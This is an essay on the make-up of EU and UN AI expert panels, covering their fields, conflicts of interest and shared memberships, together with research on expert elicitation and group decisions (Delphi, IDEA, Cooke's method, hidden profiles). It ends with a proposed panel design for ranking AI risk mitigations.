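The EU rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) and the UN rules in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set no minimum number of members from any field. The figures for the safety report come from *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026).

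The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists eight areas of expertise. Six are about AI models and the companies that make them, such as testing, technical safeguards and measuring computing power. The seventh is cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The eighth combines CBRN risks, manipulation of the public, discrimination, public health and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute had wanted the regulation itself to spell out the required expertise in more detail.

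The European Commission publishes the names, nationalities and biographies of the EU panel's members, but no count by field. Some members' fields are easy to recognise. Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu work on biosecurity, Walter Quattrociocchi studies misinformation online, and Michèle Finck and Céline Castets-Renard are law professors. The mix of nationalities is much easier to check than the mix of fields. Each of the 27 member states has at least one national on the panel, and 49 of the 60 members come from the EU, Norway or Iceland, one more than the minimum.

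The regulation puts expertise ahead of nationality, since the Commission can leave a country out if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise. Yet it sets numerical quotas only for nationality, which is a little backwards. Before the appointments, Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, criticised the quotas and asked for specialists in the most advanced models, because earlier EU expert groups had relied on generalists with mixed results.

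The UN panel leans further towards computer science. Of the 40 short biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, only one mentions cybersecurity and none mentions chemical, biological or nuclear security. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, counted two physicists and one person each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. The other members, about 32, are mostly in computing and engineering. He also found that over half the members are based in Europe and North America.

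The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may lack weapons specialists partly because it leaves out military AI, but an attack by one person with a virus is not a military matter. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, also includes security as one of its seven domains. The panel can consult outsiders informally, but this helps only if its members know what to ask.

### Ties to companies and to one another

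The EU and the UN treat company ties very differently. Nobody on the EU panel may work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must also declare relevant interests from the past five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Past jobs at AI providers don't disqualify anyone. Miles Brundage, a member, worked at OpenAI until 2024.

Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Ukraine objected to the Russian member's links to a state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The UN requires candidates to disclose such interests, but its resolution does not specify which ones disqualify a candidate.

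Some critics think even the EU rule is too weak. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that the Commission should eliminate conflicts of interest instead of managing them, because AI companies have spent heavily on influencing academics. Zenner thought some industry ties were acceptable if enough panel members had none, because many of the best researchers have had grants or testing contracts from companies.

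A panel can also draw too many members from one institution. Five members of the EU panel, including its chair, are current or former members of one centre at the University of Cambridge. Three are current members, which would exceed the UN's limit of two people from any affiliation. Yoshua Bengio sits on the EU panel, co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the safety report. Agreement among these three bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected panels.

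A panel with balanced membership can lose that balance once the work starts. For a given task, the Commission may appoint one EU panel member to lead and two to contribute, so three people could do most of the work on an opinion. Oweke notes that the UN panel's founding resolution left it to invent its own procedures. Britain asked that panel's new members to publish how they would write reports and handle disagreements. Under the UK government's procedures, the safety report's chair had the final say on the content of the first editions. Bengio (2026) describes the advisory panel's role in the latest edition as technical feedback only.

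### How older fields choose their experts

Under the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), organisers first work out which kinds of knowledge a question needs and which roles people with that knowledge have. They arrange these in a matrix, then look for experts to fill it. For a disease in imported meat, they might want a virologist, a vet who inspects animals and someone who knows the shipping trade.

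Organizers can then see any empty cell before the work begins. If the UN had drawn such a table for its panel's seven domains, the lack of security specialists would have been obvious. Publishing the table would also have helped answer the American complaint, reported by Inquirer Plus, that the UN chose the panel in a "nontransparent way".

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, distinguish conflicts of interest from biases, which people often confuse. A conflict of interest is an interest, usually financial, that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give somebody an unfair competitive advantage. A bias is a point of view. The Academies normally keep people with conflicts off a committee, and must disclose a conflict publicly if they can't avoid it. They don't exclude people for having strong opinions, but they try to balance the opinions across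 the committee. They also post the names of provisional members for public comment.

The distinction between a point of view and a conflict of interest would settle some awkward cases on an AI panel. A bias researcher who has long argued that outsiders should have access to models has a point of view, so the organisers should also look for somebody who doubts it. An auditor whose firm would win contracts if third-party audits became compulsory has a conflict of interest. Academics who would get access to models for their own research are harder to classify. They would benefit, but so would most researchers in the field, and excluding all of them would leave few people who understand the measure.

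### Keeping advocates apart from evaluators

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a research institute funded by the electricity industry each did a large study of earthquake risk to nuclear plants in the eastern United States, and their results were very different. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) investigated how such studies should use experts, and attributed much of the disagreement to procedure (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). In the Livermore study, for instance, one of five experts on ground motion had a very large influence on the average.

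The committee's solution was to give people different jobs:

- **Resource experts** supply data and explain its limits.
- **Proponents** argue for a particular theory or model, and are expected to be partisan.
- **Evaluators** question the proponents, compare the theories and judge how much support each one has.
- **Peer reviewers** watch throughout and object if the evaluators ignore a serious view.

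An evaluator's job is to represent the whole range of defensible scientific views, including those they reject. Someone can be a proponent in one session and an evaluator in another, if they say which role they are playing and can put their own theory aside.

It is hard to know whether this makes the estimates more accurate, since the earthquakes might come once in 10,000 years. But the approach suits AI panels well because it lets them hear from company staff without making those staff judges. An engineer who runs a filter could explain what it costs and how often it fails without voting on whether the law should require it.

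The chair of the EU panel can have the secretariat organise hearings with stakeholders, who may include companies, if at least three members ask. A separate Advisory Forum has 174 members from academia, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) suggested a looser arrangement for the UN, with up to three experts who have industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20 members, but nobody with direct ties to industry or government on the main committee.

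### Groups miss what only one member knows

Suppose a panel does find one excellent CBRN specialist. The others may still not learn much from that person.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose the candidate with the most good qualities. In other groups, each member read about only some of that candidate's strengths. These members could have pieced together all the information by talking, but they mostly discussed what they all already knew, and fewer than a quarter of their groups chose the best candidate.

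A later meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups whose information was split this way were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all of it.

Stasser and Titus later proposed a simple model of why this happens. If each person who knows a fact has probability *p* of mentioning it, and *n* people know it, the chance that somebody mentions it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose *p* is 30% and the panel has 12 members:

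| Number of members who know the fact | Chance that it comes up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 12 | 99% |

The model assumes that people speak independently, which isn't quite true in a meeting, but it still gives a good reason to seat several people from each field. A fact that only the CBRN specialists know is more than twice as likely to come up if the panel has three of them rather than one.

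Organisers can also raise *p*. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) had groups of three solve a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. Groups discussed more of these clues when the researchers had told everyone which member knew most about each suspect. Telling the members of an AI panel what each of them specialises in would take almost no effort.

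These experiments mostly used students who had just met and a problem with a correct answer. Professionals on a panel know roughly what their colleagues do, so they may share more information, but they may also hesitate to contradict a famous colleague. A panel choosing the five best AI mitigations also can't check its choices against a known correct answer.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Three well-known procedures are designed to get better judgments from a group of experts than an ordinary meeting does. They differ mainly in whether the experts talk to one another and whether their answers count equally.

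**Delphi**, which the MIT researchers used to study AI risks, replaces the meeting with rounds of anonymous questionnaires. The organiser summarises the answers and reasons after each round and usually reports the median of the final answers.

In an early study with a mixed panel, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) asked four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American weapons production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. The final answers, after the researchers made some corrections, ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the final answers were more accurate. Panelists may converge because they have learned something or because they don't like standing out.

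When its answers can be checked, Delphi does fairly well. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), a review by Rowe and Wright, found Delphi more accurate than averaging separate answers in 12 of 16 studies, and more accurate than ordinary discussion in five of eight. Many of the studies used students or general-knowledge questions, so they are only a rough guide to how Delphi works with specialists.

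**The IDEA protocol** adds a discussion. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two.
2. The group sees all the answers without names. A facilitator asks why they differ and whether people understood the question in the same way.
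3. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. The organiser combines these, usually by taking a plain average.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*, tried this on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They assigned 76 people to eight groups and later compared their answers with what had happened. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual answers. The discussion and second round improved the answers further, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording, which was also a problem in the 2024 AI survey.

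**Cooke's method**, which Roger Cooke developed for engineering risks, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true answer should fall below the lowest value, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest.

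Suppose expert A's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1, and expert B's are 5, 5, 5 and 5. Half the true answers fell outside B's ranges, which should have contained 90% of them. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. It is about 0.83 for A and 0.0001 for B. The organisers get each expert's weight by multiplying the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so B would have almost no influence on the result.

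Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. They calculated the performance weights from some of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 studies on a score that combines calibration and narrow ranges. Equal weights were better calibrated, but their ranges were about twice as wide by the paper's measure. An earlier check by Clemen (2008) found a smaller advantage, with performance weights ahead in nine of 14 studies.

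For AI mitigations, a bigger problem is finding the test questions. Researchers could easily ask how often a filter will block a set of dangerous requests. It is much harder to write a question with a checkable answer about whether transparent governance prevents discrimination. If most of the test questions were about models, AI safety specialists would probably earn the most weight, and the organisers would have unintentionally changed the balance between fields. A panel that wants to use Cooke's method should calculate the weights separately within each field, or stick to equal ones.

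### Status and diversity

Without test questions, organisers usually pick panellists by reputation. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts in several fields to rate themselves and one another, then to answer questions with known answers. The experts broadly agreed about who would do best, but status was a poor guide to who did, and experience and publication records were also unreliable.

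The study suggests that an AI panel loses little by choosing a mid-career infrastructure specialist over a famous one, though it doesn't show that qualifications are worthless, because everybody in it already had some. Zenner wanted members in their twenties and thirties on the EU panel because they do much of the work.

The case for diversity is more controversial. Hong and Page (2004) simulated problem-solvers searching for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a different search rule. Teams of the ten best individual solvers averaged 92.6 out of 100, while teams of ten random solvers averaged 94.5. The best solvers had similar rules and got stuck at the same points, whereas someone on the random team could usually find a higher value.

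People often cite this result as proof that diversity beats ability. Thompson (2014) objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the accompanying theorem is trivial mathematics and that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. Grim and colleagues (2019) then changed the simulation so that skill at one problem carried over to similar ones, as real expertise usually does, and teams of the best solvers often did better.

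A simpler piece of arithmetic is more useful for choosing a panel. When a group averages its estimates, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the truth is 25 and three people guess 10, 20 and 30:

- Their average squared error is (225 + 25 + 25) ÷ 3 = 91.7.
- The variance around their mean of 20 is (100 + 0 + 100) ÷ 3 = 66.7.
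- The squared error of the group's average is 91.7 − 66.7 = 25.

If a fourth person guesses 0, the variance rises to 125, but the average squared error rises to 225, so the group's squared error quadruples to 100. A new member who disagrees helps the group only if they know enough for the extra variance to outweigh the extra error. This supports seating people from different fields who each know something relevant, but not adding people just because they disagree.

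### A design for ranking AI mitigations

A regulator such as the AI Office could use all this to decide which five measures to check first at the companies it supervises.

**The decision and the harms come first.** The organisers should write down the question and the harms before considering whom to invite. A good choice is the four harms from the 2024 survey plus loss of control, so that AI safety specialists also have a harm from their own field to rate. The list of measures should be short, perhaps ten, and two or three should be jobs for somebody other than an AI company, such as screening DNA orders, so that the panel can report if the best remedy lies outside those companies. No experiment shows that this order of work gives better rankings, but the outside reviewers of the Environmental Protection Agency's project complained, among other things, that its list was poor.

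**Then draw the grid.** With four people from each field, a panel would have 20 members:

| Field | Two people who study the problem | Two people who deal with it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Researchers on how models and safeguards fail | Staff of independent testing organisations |
| CBRN | A biosecurity researcher and a chemical weapons specialist | A DNA screening manager and a public health official |
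| Critical infrastructure | Researchers on failures that spread between services | Security staff from a power company and a hospital |
| Democratic processes | Researchers on elections and propaganda | An election official and a fact-checker |
| Bias | Researchers on unfair systems | An equality investigator and an auditor of hiring software |

Four is a compromise. The model of group discussion suggests that three or four is much better than one, but no study shows the right number for a panel like this. The second column is also a judgement, and it should bring in people like grid operators, who were scarce in the 2024 survey.

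**People who would carry out the measures should also take part.** Perhaps six engineers and managers from AI companies could act as resource experts, explaining the cost and difficulty of each measure and filling in the same rating forms. The organisers would publish their answers in a separate row and, as a precaution, leave them out of the panel's totals, because people in industry have been less keen than others on notifying public authorities. Under the Academies' rules, the answers of any auditor who stands to win contracts would go in the same row.

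**Members first rate the measures privately.** Pairing each of ten measures with each of five harms makes 50 questions. For each question, members estimate by what percentage the measure would reduce the harm over three years if companies carried it out about as well as they usually follow such rules. They also state how confident they are, or say that they don't know. At 90 seconds a question, this takes an hour and a quarter.

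The confidence answers show whether a low score means "this won't work" or "I have no idea", two responses that the 2024 percentages combined. They should not be used as weights, because confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy.

**Next, the organisers compare own-field and other-field ratings.** They take the median estimate of the four specialists in a harm and the median of the other 16 members. These figures are invented:

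| Measure and harm | Own field | Other fields | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, against CBRN risks | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Audits, against bias | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| Information security, against power cuts | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Incident reports, against harm to elections | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

The panel should spend most of its meeting on the last row. The democracy specialists might explain that a propaganda campaign runs on social media, so the AI company never learns of an incident to report. Somebody from AI safety might reply that companies can spot the accounts that produced the messages. Each side knows something the other doesn't, and groups in that situation usually do badly if nobody directs the discussion.

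The facilitator should start by telling the panel what each member's expertise is, and should ask for facts before preferences. If the four specialists in one field disagree widely, the panel should also take time to discuss why, because it would be wrong to present their median as the field's view.

Everybody then rates again, privately. Suppose the other fields' median for incident reports falls to 12% and the democracy specialists' rises to 8%. The panel has mostly resolved the disagreement, and readers can see which groups changed their ratings. If the gap instead stays at 25 points, the organisers should report both medians rather than an average that almost nobody on the panel believes.

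**Finally, the organisers publish the results by field** for both rounds, with the written reasons and any dissents. They should show the ranking with each person counted equally and with each field counted equally, since the two gave different orders in the 2024 survey. The AI Office should decide how much weight each harm gets because, unlike the panel, it answers to the public. Dissents should be published because a regulator can't otherwise tell a consensus from a narrow majority, not because there is experimental evidence that publishing them improves accuracy.

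The evidence is strongest for the private ratings, the discussion and the second round, though most of it concerns estimates of facts rather than judgements about policy. The grid, the separate row for companies and the division of work between the panel and the AI Office are based mainly on experience in other fields and on common sense.

A panel of twenty can examine the reasons for a view, but it is too small to show how common that view is in each field. To measure differences between fields, the organisers would need a separate survey using the same questions. With 30 people per field, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, compared with about 35 points for the eight infrastructure specialists in the 2024 survey. At that survey's response rate of 25%, finding 150 respondents would take about 600 invitations.

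### Costs and objections

If each of the 26 participants spends four hours reading, two and a half hours rating and eight hours in meetings, the panel takes about 380 hours, not counting the organisers' work. That is modest compared with the larger SSHAC studies, which can take years and cost millions of dollars, but it is still a lot of time for a ranking that a new model might make out of date.

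Delay may be the most serious objection. The climate panel, often proposed as a model for AI bodies, takes six to seven years to complete each cycle of reports, as Oweke notes, but the UN's AI panel has to report every year. Some questions can't wait even a few months. On 9 October 2026 the EU panel held a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of models. Drawing a grid and inviting 600 people to a survey first would have taken too long. A regulator could run the full procedure every year or two and let a few members handle emergencies, as long as it says which fields they came from.

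Organisers who try to fill every cell in a grid can also end up appointing token members. Zenner doubted that very small countries could each supply an expert on the most advanced AI, and narrow fields might also have too few experts. If the organisers can't find a second chemical weapons specialist with time to take part, they should state publicly that the seat is empty and consult a specialist by phone, rather than appoint someone who has written only one article on the subject.

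Giving five fields equal numbers of seats could create a false balance by suggesting that they are all equally informed about every measure. An election official's opinion of unlearning, for example, deserves little weight. Separate own-field ratings help with this for harms but not for techniques, which AI safety specialists usually understand best. The organisers could reduce the problem by letting members skip techniques they don't understand, but they would have to report how many people skipped each one.

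A small specialist panel is often the better choice. To find out whether a filter stops requests for help with making a pathogen, a regulator needs a few biologists and a few people who are good at breaking filters. They could test it in a week, and democracy specialists would only slow them down. Skill at similar problems carries over well to such a narrow question, and Grim and colleagues found that the best solvers could beat a diverse team when skill carries over.

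The argument is much weaker when the question is whether the filter should come before a bias audit. Biologists can estimate what the filter would prevent, but they have no special knowledge of unfair hiring, and comparing an epidemic with discrimination is not a biological question. A specialist panel ranks different kinds of harm faster mainly because it leaves out the people who would disagree.
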